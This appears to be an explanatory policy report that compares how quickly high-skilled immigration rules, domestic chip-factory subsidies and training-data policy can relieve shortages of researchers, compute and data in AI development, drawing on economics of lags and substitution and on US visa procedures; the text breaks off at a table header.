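# Immigration reform, chip factories and synthetic data: how quickly each can ease shortages in AI development

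## The three inputs, the three levers and how to measure a lever's speed

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need skilled people, computing power and training data to build a new model. Each can run short, and governments can respond by admitting more foreign researchers and engineers, helping to pay for domestic chip factories, and changing which data developers may use. Those data include synthetic data, which a model or program produces instead of people writing or recording them.

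A new visa rule, a chip factory and a dataset help AI developers at different speeds because each reaches them by a different route, with its own delays. The world's computing power also multiplies every year, so a measure that looks large when it is announced may be small by the time it takes effect. Any comparison of speed therefore depends on what "fast" means and when the measurement starts.

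### How developers make a frontier model

The "frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time and the developers that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models are neural networks, which are layers of connected nodes. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. Developers train a network on examples instead of writing out the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes mistakes on these examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers train models in stages, which need different data.

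In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers measure the text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts the requirement at trillions of raw tokens. Pretraining is also often the stage that takes the most computing power, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

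GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a small example by present standards. Ben Buchanan described how OpenAI built it in a paper that year for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. OpenAI's engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then trained a network with around 175 billion weights on high-performance computers for days, until it could predict the next word well enough to write whole paragraphs.

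After pretraining, a network has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers, which people have written or selected, so that it follows instructions and behaves as the developers intend. ARI estimates that fine-tuning takes millions of curated examples, far less material than pretraining but of much higher quality.

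In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training strengthens whatever led to the success. This stage needs millions of tasks with known solutions, or interactive environments where the model can act. It also needs a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. Computing power matters too, because the model has to generate many attempts.

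Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are in use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training. The change matters for data policy because shortages of ordinary web text and of checkable tasks call for different remedies.

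AI developers use computing power, or "compute", for much more than training final models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. Epoch AI had also estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments require both people and compute, because researchers come up with the ideas and need chips to test them.

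AI development needs several kinds of workers. ARI distinguishes research scientists, who come up with new methods, from research engineers, who build the software for fast experiments. Data center engineers keep very large groups of chips working together, and product engineers turn a model into something the public can use. An immigration rule that brings in one of these groups does not necessarily relieve a shortage of another.

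### The AI triad, and why talent joined it

Buchanan's paper also summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan gave policymakers a simple name for data, algorithms and computing power, the "AI triad". Computer scientists had long used the same division. Buchanan added the argument that it could organize policy, because a government has different instruments for each part.

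A government can subsidize a factory or open an archive, but it has no direct way to order a better algorithm. It can, however, influence how many people are in a position to invent one. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), also at CSET, had already focused on people in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, calling human capital "a key determinant of nations' strength in AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists data, specialized labor and computational resources as what a developer must have, and estimates that acquiring them to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

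ARI adds energy as a separate input. Electricity matters to AI mainly through compute, because chips can't run without it. Including it is still useful, because more chips increase the compute in use only if there is power to run them.

A policy lever is a rule, subsidy or permission that a government can change in order to alter the supply of an input. The three inputs have one each:

- High-skilled immigration rules decide how many foreign researchers and engineers may come, work and stay.
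- Support for domestic chip manufacturing, in the form of subsidies, tax credits and quicker permits, aims to bring more fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) onto a country's own soil.
- Policy on synthetic and other training data settles what developers may train on, which public datasets they can obtain, and how far they may use the output of other models.

### A bottleneck is more than a high price

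A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. For example, a laboratory with 50,000 chips and 100 researchers, each able to keep 1,000 chips busy with experiments, uses only half of its researchers' capacity. It could double the number of experiments by adding 50,000 chips, but adding 50 researchers would not increase it at all. Chips are therefore the bottleneck, regardless of chip prices or researchers' salaries.

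ARI takes this view of AI as a whole, describing systems as "only as strong as their weakest input". Output is the minimum of what each input could support on its own. In practice, laboratories can partly substitute one input for another. Good researchers can design experiments that use fewer chips, and generated data can sometimes replace human data. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another, while output stays the same, with the elasticity of substitution. The minimum rule applies when this elasticity is zero. The higher it is, the less a shortage of any one input limits output.

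An input is only a cost, not a bottleneck, if a buyer can get more of it by paying more. The same input can be a cost to one company and a bottleneck for the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Compute had become a cost for Anthropic, but the number of chips in the world did not change, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent across the industry. Paying more can move chips between companies within weeks or months, but increasing the total requires making more chips.

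The bottleneck also depends on which output is in question. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, describes the bottleneck as slow adoption of AI in large organizations, not the supply of models. That may be correct for the use of AI across the economy, but it explains little about what holds back the development of the next model, and experts disagree about that. Buchanan was already arguing in the summer of 2020 that Americans should shift their focus from data to compute.

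### Three lags

Economists have long separated the time a government takes to act from the time its action takes to work. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), as quoted in the Brookings paper *Fiscal Monetary Activism*, Milton Friedman listed three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. Economists now usually call the first two together the inside lag and the third the outside lag.

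For AI inputs, it helps to divide the outside lag again, because a shortage does not end when the first engineer arrives or the first chip leaves a factory.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Example: a subsidy for a chip factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (inside) | a shortage appears | officials notice it | officials see that the country depends on foreign fabs |
| Decision lag (inside) | someone proposes a policy | the policy takes legal effect | a bill becomes law |
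| Delivery lag (outside) | the policy takes legal effect | the first added people, chips or data arrive | the new fab ships its first working chips |
| Ramp-up (outside) | the first added supply arrives | supply reaches full volume | the fab runs at its planned capacity |

Friedman suspected that the inside and outside lags trade off against each other. Government spending takes a long time to change, but once it changes it affects employment almost at once. A central bank can act quickly, but its actions take longer to have an effect. Friedman called this analysis highly conjectural and said no trustworthy evidence existed on the length of the outside lag. The monetary economists Cagan and Schwartz, reviewing later studies, pointed out that a long outside lag can cancel the advantage of a short inside one.

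It is useful to look for this trade-off among the AI levers, but it may not always appear. A factory subsidy can need a vote in the legislature and then years of construction, which makes it slow on both counts. Friedman feared that a late measure would arrive after the economy had turned and push it the wrong way. A late measure on AI inputs usually still pushes the right way, but by then the input has grown much larger or is no longer the bottleneck.

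The AI Action Plan shows why the decision lag alone is a poor guide to a lever's speed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists July 23, 2025 as the date of both the plan's proposal and its enactment, so the decision lag is zero. For scientific data, the plan directs a committee to recommend quality standards, tells agencies to set up secure computing environments, and suggests that they "explore" a genome-sequencing program on federal lands. None of this gave developers more data by the next day, and nearly all the waiting for a document of this kind falls in the delivery lag.

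Delays of a few months also matter. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. (The H100 is a widely used AI processor and the standard unit for comparing chips.) If installation takes one quarter, the equivalent of only about 16 million H100s was running at that date, a fifth less than had been sold. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million.

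### Size, reversibility and who can act

A lever that acts quickly may still add little supply. A lever's size is the supply it adds at full volume, and this figure is most informative as a share of the supply that would exist at that date without the lever. A thousand extra engineers would be a large addition to a small country's AI sector but a minor one in the United States.

Reversibility covers both whether a later government can undo a policy and what happens to the supply once the policy is gone. President Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI without a vote in Congress, but repealing a statute requires one. A completed fab remains after the policy ends, even if it loses money, and so do the copies people have made of a published dataset. An engineer whose visa depends on a rule may have to leave when the rule changes, and others may decide not to come because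 they expect it to change.

It also matters who can pull the lever. In the United States, the president and the agencies can change many rules on their own authority, but large subsidies need money from Congress. Companies can take some of the most important steps without waiting for the government, including generating synthetic data, renting chips and raising salaries.

Executive action can be slow. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan, who was a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, recalled how the United States came to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The reasoning had been written down by 2019 and 2020. A small group of officials took it up when they arrived in 2021, and the controls came in October 2022. The measure required no legislation, but it still took well over a year of work between agencies. Buchanan thought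 some of the delay was appropriate, given the stakes for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and for trade with China. The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed in 2022, subsidizes American chip factories. Buchanan described it as a supply chain policy that a person could support without believing in very powerful AI. A lever with several groups of supporters may be harder to reverse.

### The moving target

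Suppose that the compute in use multiplies by a factor *r* every year, and that a policy raises it by a share *g* above what it would otherwise have been. Growth alone would have produced the same increase after *t* years, where *r*^*t* = 1 + *g*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1 + *g*) / ln *r*.

If a policy adds 20 percent to a country's compute, and compute triples each year, then *t* = ln 1.2 / ln 3 = 0.182 / 1.099, which is 0.166 years, or about two months. The policy gives the country the compute it would otherwise have had about two months later.

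The tripling is an assumption, and the latest measured rate is somewhat lower. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 5, 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. At that rate, the extra 20 percent equals about 2.4 months of growth.

Other measurements give different answers because they cover different things. Sales count only the compute added in a given period, while the stock of compute in use still reflects the very fast growth of 2023, when quarterly additions rose about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which is the source of the round number. Its *AI chip production* dataset, with estimates from January 2026, shows total capacity growing 3.3 times a year since 2022. A more recent entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated November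 18, 2026, reports growth of 2.6 times over a year. Individual developers' compute and their largest training runs have grown faster than the world total.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Worth of an extra 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use (assumption) | 3 times | 2.0 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.4 months |
| World computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 times | 2.3 months |
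| World computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.8 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 1.6 months |
| Compute for training frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 months |

The choice of rate changes the result by a few weeks. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of chips. If growth does slow, any given percentage will correspond to more time.

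Delay makes a far larger difference than the choice of rate. The calculation above assumes that the policy adds 20 percent to whatever exists when the new supply arrives, but governments usually plan in fixed quantities, such as a number of chips or a sum of money. Suppose a program will add 20 percent of *today's* compute, and the chips arrive in three years. If compute triples annually, the total will be 27 times as large by then, and the addition will be only 0.7 percent of it. That equals about two and a half days of growth, or about five days at the measured rate of 2.5 times a year. Even the fastest private projects face this problem. Epoch AI puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data center at 2.1 years, during which compute would grow about sevenfold at the measured rate and tenfold if it tripled annually.

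A policy that changes the growth rate, and not only the level, avoids the problem. If it raised a country's annual growth from 3 times to 3.6 times, the country would gain another two months every year for as long as the higher rate lasted.

The same formula gives very different results for slow-growing inputs. Suppose the number of AI researchers in a country were growing by 20 percent a year. An immigration reform that added 20 percent would then be worth a full year of growth in researchers. A year of growth in researchers may do less for AI than two months of growth in compute, so the reform is not necessarily six times as valuable as the chips. But a given number of added researchers shrinks as a share of the total much more slowly than a given number of added chips, so a lever on people can take longer to work and still be useful.

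Counting in months also reminds readers why the American lead in compute matters. Buchanan defended the lead on the grounds that it "buys us time", and argued that a country gets no credit for that time if it fails to use it.

### Who is behind, and in what

A lagging actor is a country or company whose best models or inputs are behind the frontier. The same actor can lead in one input and lag in another.

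China lags the United States in chips. Drawing on customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

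The United States has most of the chips but lags in making them. American companies design the leading AI processors and rely mainly on fabs in Taiwan, especially TSMC's, to produce them. Buchanan said the CHIPS Act aimed to restore the kind of domestic manufacturing the country had decades ago. The United States can therefore have plenty of chips despite its shortage of fabs, as long as trade with Taiwan continues.

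At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had compute equal to about 615,000 H100s and OpenAI had about 1,743,000, by Epoch AI's median estimates. At OpenAI's growth rate of fourfold a year, that gap equals nine months of growth. More compute does not always mean better models. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, although the ranges of the two estimates overlap. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still judged DeepMind to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself.

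A lag in models can also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

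## Which input is actually scarce: talent, compute or data

Adding an input quickly achieves little if developers already have plenty of it. Some people argue that the scarce input is talent, others that it is compute, and others that it is data. The main evidence for talent is a 2022 survey of American AI researchers. The evidence for compute is more recent and comes from frontier developers, some of which now ration chips among their own staff. The case for data is harder to check, because developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on it.

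### What researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a CSET survey conducted mostly in June 2022, with pilots that spring and a small follow-up in July. The survey went to researchers at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and to technical staff in industry found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, which is why CSET cites more than 400 respondents and the conference paper more than 500.

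Respondents rated how much each input had mattered to the project they thought had contributed most to their field. They also chose what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled. Other questions concerned AI as a whole.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the respondent's most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
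| First priority if the budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

Respondents said compute had contributed most to past progress but expected more from better algorithms in future (53 percent strongly agreed). They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because of compute. Still, 76 percent had revised their project plans at least "sometimes" because they had too little compute.

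The exception was people who already used a lot of compute. They worried more about getting enough and changed their plans more often because they lacked it. Academics with very high use were the most worried group.

In an interview with AIhub, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita offered the explanation that academics without much compute had already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that need little. Someone who gave up on large models in 2019 would not have reported in 2022 that compute was holding up their work. The survey therefore measured what limited the research people had chosen, which may differ from what would limit the research they would do with more chips.

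The survey also misses most of what matters at the frontier today, because it took place months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two thirds of the complete answers came from academics. Its highest bracket for compute use began at 500,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges come to 86 million GPU-hours, more than 170 times that threshold.

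Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute was already holding back the largest models, but thought that this affected only a small minority of researchers. Their results still give a government that wants to help a university department a reason to fund people before chips. The results are much less informative about that small minority, which includes the developers that a lagging actor would have to catch up with.

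### Compute at the frontier since 2025

In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a well-known AI researcher who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

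Other researchers have left for similar reasons. Anna Goldie, who left Google to co-found a start-up, told The Star that she had found as much computing power outside the company as Google had offered her to stay. She added, "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission" (*Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* that the shortage extends to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips.

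Researchers always want more equipment, so such complaints are weak evidence by themselves. Spending is better evidence because it shows what developers will pay for. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

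Developers also seem unable to get enough compute even at these prices, which makes it a bottleneck as well as a cost. Axios, in *AI's compute wars* (2026), expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Campbell Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

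Developers have also rationed compute among their customers. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. Chips that serve customers are not available for research, so growth in use can leave researchers short of compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for generated tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as Google's traffic. The analysis also found that chips in place at the end of 2025 could have handled the world's current traffic if most requests were fairly short.

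The shortage does not affect everyone. In December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A start-up with few customers can have spare chips while Google's researchers are short of them.

Frontier developers need so much compute partly because research consumes most of what they spend on developing models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on running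 experiments, generating training data and training models they never released.

These are shares of spending, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher. The OpenAI figure also depends on press reports about investor documents. But the pattern is similar in three companies of very different size. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained it by saying that researchers "need a lot of chips" to try out new ideas "at a big enough scale", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

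### Why a data shortage is hard to see

Data could limit progress in a way that this evidence would not reveal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat data as a separate input in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one that could stop models from improving even when people and chips are plentiful. They found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on it.

The stock of text written by people is finite. Developers can get around this by finding algorithms that learn more from each token, which some researchers think accounts for most algorithmic progress. They can also use chips to generate data, but they then record the cost as compute, so a developer that is short of good data may look to outsiders as if it is short of chips.

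Epoch AI suggests that most of what economists measure as "algorithmic progress", which observers credit to clever researchers, might come from better data. If so, part of the most sought-after researchers' work is making and selecting data, and an extra researcher can relieve a data shortage.

### How far one input can replace another

Whether people can make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists usually work with a formula in which this number is constant. For research it can be written

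*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for research, *L* is research labor, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of compute. The formula has two extremes:

- With perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and ρ is 1, so the formula becomes *F* = γ*K* + (1 − γ)*L*. An extra researcher adds the same amount however few chips there are, and neither input can be a bottleneck.
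- With fixed proportions, σ is 0 and *F* is whichever of *K* and *L* is smaller, if both are measured so that they start out in balance. This is ARI's weakest-input rule.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of one limits how much research can be done, however much of the other there is.

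The table gives the effect of adding researchers while compute stays the same, for equal weights (γ = 0.5) and a starting effort of 1.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
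| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact value of σ hardly matters for a doubling, unless it is close to zero, but it matters enormously for very large additions. The effect of an immigration reform that adds 20 percent to a country's researchers therefore depends much less on σ than the effect of huge numbers of AI agents doing research. Even when inputs are complements, progress can speed up a lot before it reaches the ceiling. The row for σ = 0.83 matches an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold.

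Human labor can cap research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that, if labor and compute are complements and some tasks need a person, this cap remains even when compute is unlimited.

For small changes, company accounts give a rough answer without an estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that, if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more of an input equals that input's share of spending. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, so compute was 75 percent of the two combined. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in half a year, so its compute share was 72 percent. By this rule, 1 percent more compute would raise research effort by about 0.7 percent, and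 1 percent more staff would raise it by about 0.3 percent.

The staff figures include people who do no research, so the true share of research labor is lower. The rule also assumes that a company can buy as much as it wants at the going price. If a developer would buy more chips at that price than it can get, they are worth more to it than its spending suggests. Correcting for either problem raises the estimated importance of compute.

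*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It forecasts the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its forecast, if compute grew half as fast, that length would grow about 45 percent more slowly, even if human researchers kept contributing as before. But the calculation assumes σ = 1, so it isn't evidence of how well people can replace chips.

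### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one developer in one year. Their method relies on prices, because σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious developer increases compute per researcher when a researcher's pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

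Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and developers bought much more of it for each employee. Whitfill and Wu used this shift to estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments at or near the size of the developer's latest model, so when models grow tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much compute. The estimate then dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero means that the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

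Both versions start from the fact that wages fell as a share of spending. In the first, developers spent a growing share on compute as its price fell, as buyers do when they can substitute one input for another. In the second, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Developers still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do when they cannot do without something.

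The choice between the versions depends on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If a researcher can reliably test an idea at a thousandth of full size, skill saves a great deal of compute. But Epoch AI notes that a handful of innovations that help mainly at large scale may account for much of the measured progress. Small experiments could easily miss such innovations. This favors the second version, though the numbers behind it are weaker.

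No developer had published its research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". The later accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that developers divide their compute differently.

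The first estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. The best test would be to randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get, but that is expensive. A cheaper test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, research would need labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions.

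Until someone does this, a value below 1 seems the better guess for frontier research, because developers keep paying for ever larger experiments and their researchers leave when they cannot run them. The $2.7 billion for Shazeer is consistent with this, because the formula treats all researchers as identical, whereas a person who picks better experiments makes every chip more useful. Exceptional talent can be extremely valuable at a company where an average recruit would mainly lengthen the queue for chips.

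### Three overnight gifts

Suppose a lagging developer about the size of MiniMax received one of the inputs immediately. Its R&D compute budget is about $140 million a year, which pays for about 8,000 chips running all year at $2 per chip-hour.

A developer given ten trillion good tokens could use them almost at once. Training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses to process that token. For a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek-R1 does, the total is 2.2 × 10^24 calculations. If the chips run at a quarter of their top speed, training takes about 2.5 million chip-hours and costs $5 million. With 5,000 chips, it would take three weeks.

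The model would probably be much better than others of its size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its scale with a sixth of the tokens, thanks partly to better data. But the run would use less than a quarter of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute that went into GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A run at the top of the estimated range would cost $110 million and take up most of the year's budget. The developer would therefore run short of compute within weeks, when it tried to train a bigger model on the same tokens. The developer would also need tasks and environments for reinforcement learning, which text alone does not provide.

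Adding **1,000 top researchers** would bring knowledge of what works at the frontier, which could save a developer such as MiniMax many experiments. If their knowledge had removed the need for experiments entirely, MiniMax could have spent its whole $140 million on final training runs instead of about $32 million. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, so the gap in spending on final runs would have shrunk from 15-fold to about 3.4-fold.

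In reality they would need time and experiments to rebuild what they knew. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A new training run takes perhaps three more months, so it is reasonable to expect one much improved model by the end of the first year.

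After that the researchers would want to try their own ideas, and each would have eight chips. With OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute budget, the same thousand people would have had 35 times as much compute. The shortage would be worse if their pay came out of the same budget. At $350,000 each, roughly what junior research scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic, their pay would total two and a half times what the developer spends on R&D compute.

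The same gift would do more for SpaceXAI, which had compute equal to about 615 H100s for each newcomer at the end of 2025. The company now rents some of its capacity to competitors despite the chip shortage, so it may well be short of people who could make better use of it.

**A finished leading-edge fab** makes more sense as a gift to a country. Suppose it comes with trained staff and a chip design already adapted to its machines, and processes 20,000 wafers a month. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If half of them work, the fab makes 600,000 working processors a month.

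The first processors would start running after about seven months, because a wafer spends around three months in the fab, packaging and testing take several weeks, and installation in a data center may take another three months. By the end of the year as many as three million could be running, well above the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This is by far the largest of the three gifts, but it would take the longest to arrive.

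It would also depend on things the fab does not make. Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running, so three million processors need 15 million stacks. Three companies, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, supply this memory, and The Next Web calls it the most-cited choke point in AI hardware. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, requires a separate plant. The processors alone would draw about 2.1 gigawatts, and data centers on that scale take around two years to build.

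In the United States, which can already buy processors from Taiwan, memory and power would probably become the limiting factors before the end of the first year, and many of the new processors would sit in storage. China has much less access to leading-edge fabs and makes few advanced chips itself, so a larger share of the new processors would add to its computing capacity, provided it could get the memory to go with them.

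## How fast immigration rules change who can come and stay

Most foreign researchers in American AI laboratories first came to the United States as students, and they needed new permission from the government at each later stage of their careers. More than 40 percent of people in the country with doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) are foreign-born, according to *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026). Three quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the country in 2023.

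How quickly a reform works depends largely on which stage of this route it changes. The president and the agencies control some stages almost completely, but at others Congress has fixed the number of places by law.

### From student visa to green card

The usual starting point is the F-1 student visa, which has no annual limit. While enrolled, students can take internships through Curricular Practical Training (CPT). After graduating, they can work for a year through Optional Practical Training (OPT), and STEM graduates can add two more years. Students may apply for OPT up to 90 days before finishing their degree, so a new graduate can start work within weeks of leaving university. According to O'Brien, more college-educated professionals enter the American workforce each year through OPT than through any work visa program.

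The H-1B is the main work visa for jobs that require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year for companies, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from this cap and can hire at any time of year.

Companies hiring through the H-1B cap have to follow a yearly cycle. In the latest round, employers registered their candidates between March 4 and March 19, 2026, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides most immigration cases, was to select among them by March 31, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. Employers then had 90 days from April 1 to file full petitions, and the new workers could start no earlier than October 1, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Completes Fiscal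 Year 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026). A candidate with a job offer in early March could start in about seven months. Someone who received an offer on March 20 had to wait for the 2027 round and could not start for more than 18 months.

Researchers with a strong record can avoid the annual H-1B cycle with an O-1A visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no cap, and petitions can be filed at any time of year. Applicants without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, including awards, original contributions and high pay. For an extra fee, USCIS promises a first response within 15 business days. Preparing the evidence and getting a consular appointment usually take longer.

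The last stage is permanent residence, or a "green card". Most employers must first obtain a labor certification, the Department of Labor's finding that no qualified American worker is available. Certification took 336 days as of October 5, 2026, down from 501 at the end of May, according to *Legal immigration in numbers* (Esterline, 2026). Workers who apply in the extraordinary-ability category, EB-1A, do not need a labor certification.

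Congress limits employment-based green cards to about 140,000 a year, including those for family members, and people born in any one country can normally receive only 7 percent of them. In October 2025, green cards for professionals with advanced degrees were available to people born in India only if their cases began before April 2013, and to people born in China only if theirs began before April 2021. People waiting can usually keep extending their H-1B status, so the backlog rarely forces researchers to leave. But it makes changing jobs or starting a company harder, and it exposes them to every later change in the H-1B rules.

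| Stage | Annual limit | Time needed | Agencies can change | Only Congress can change |
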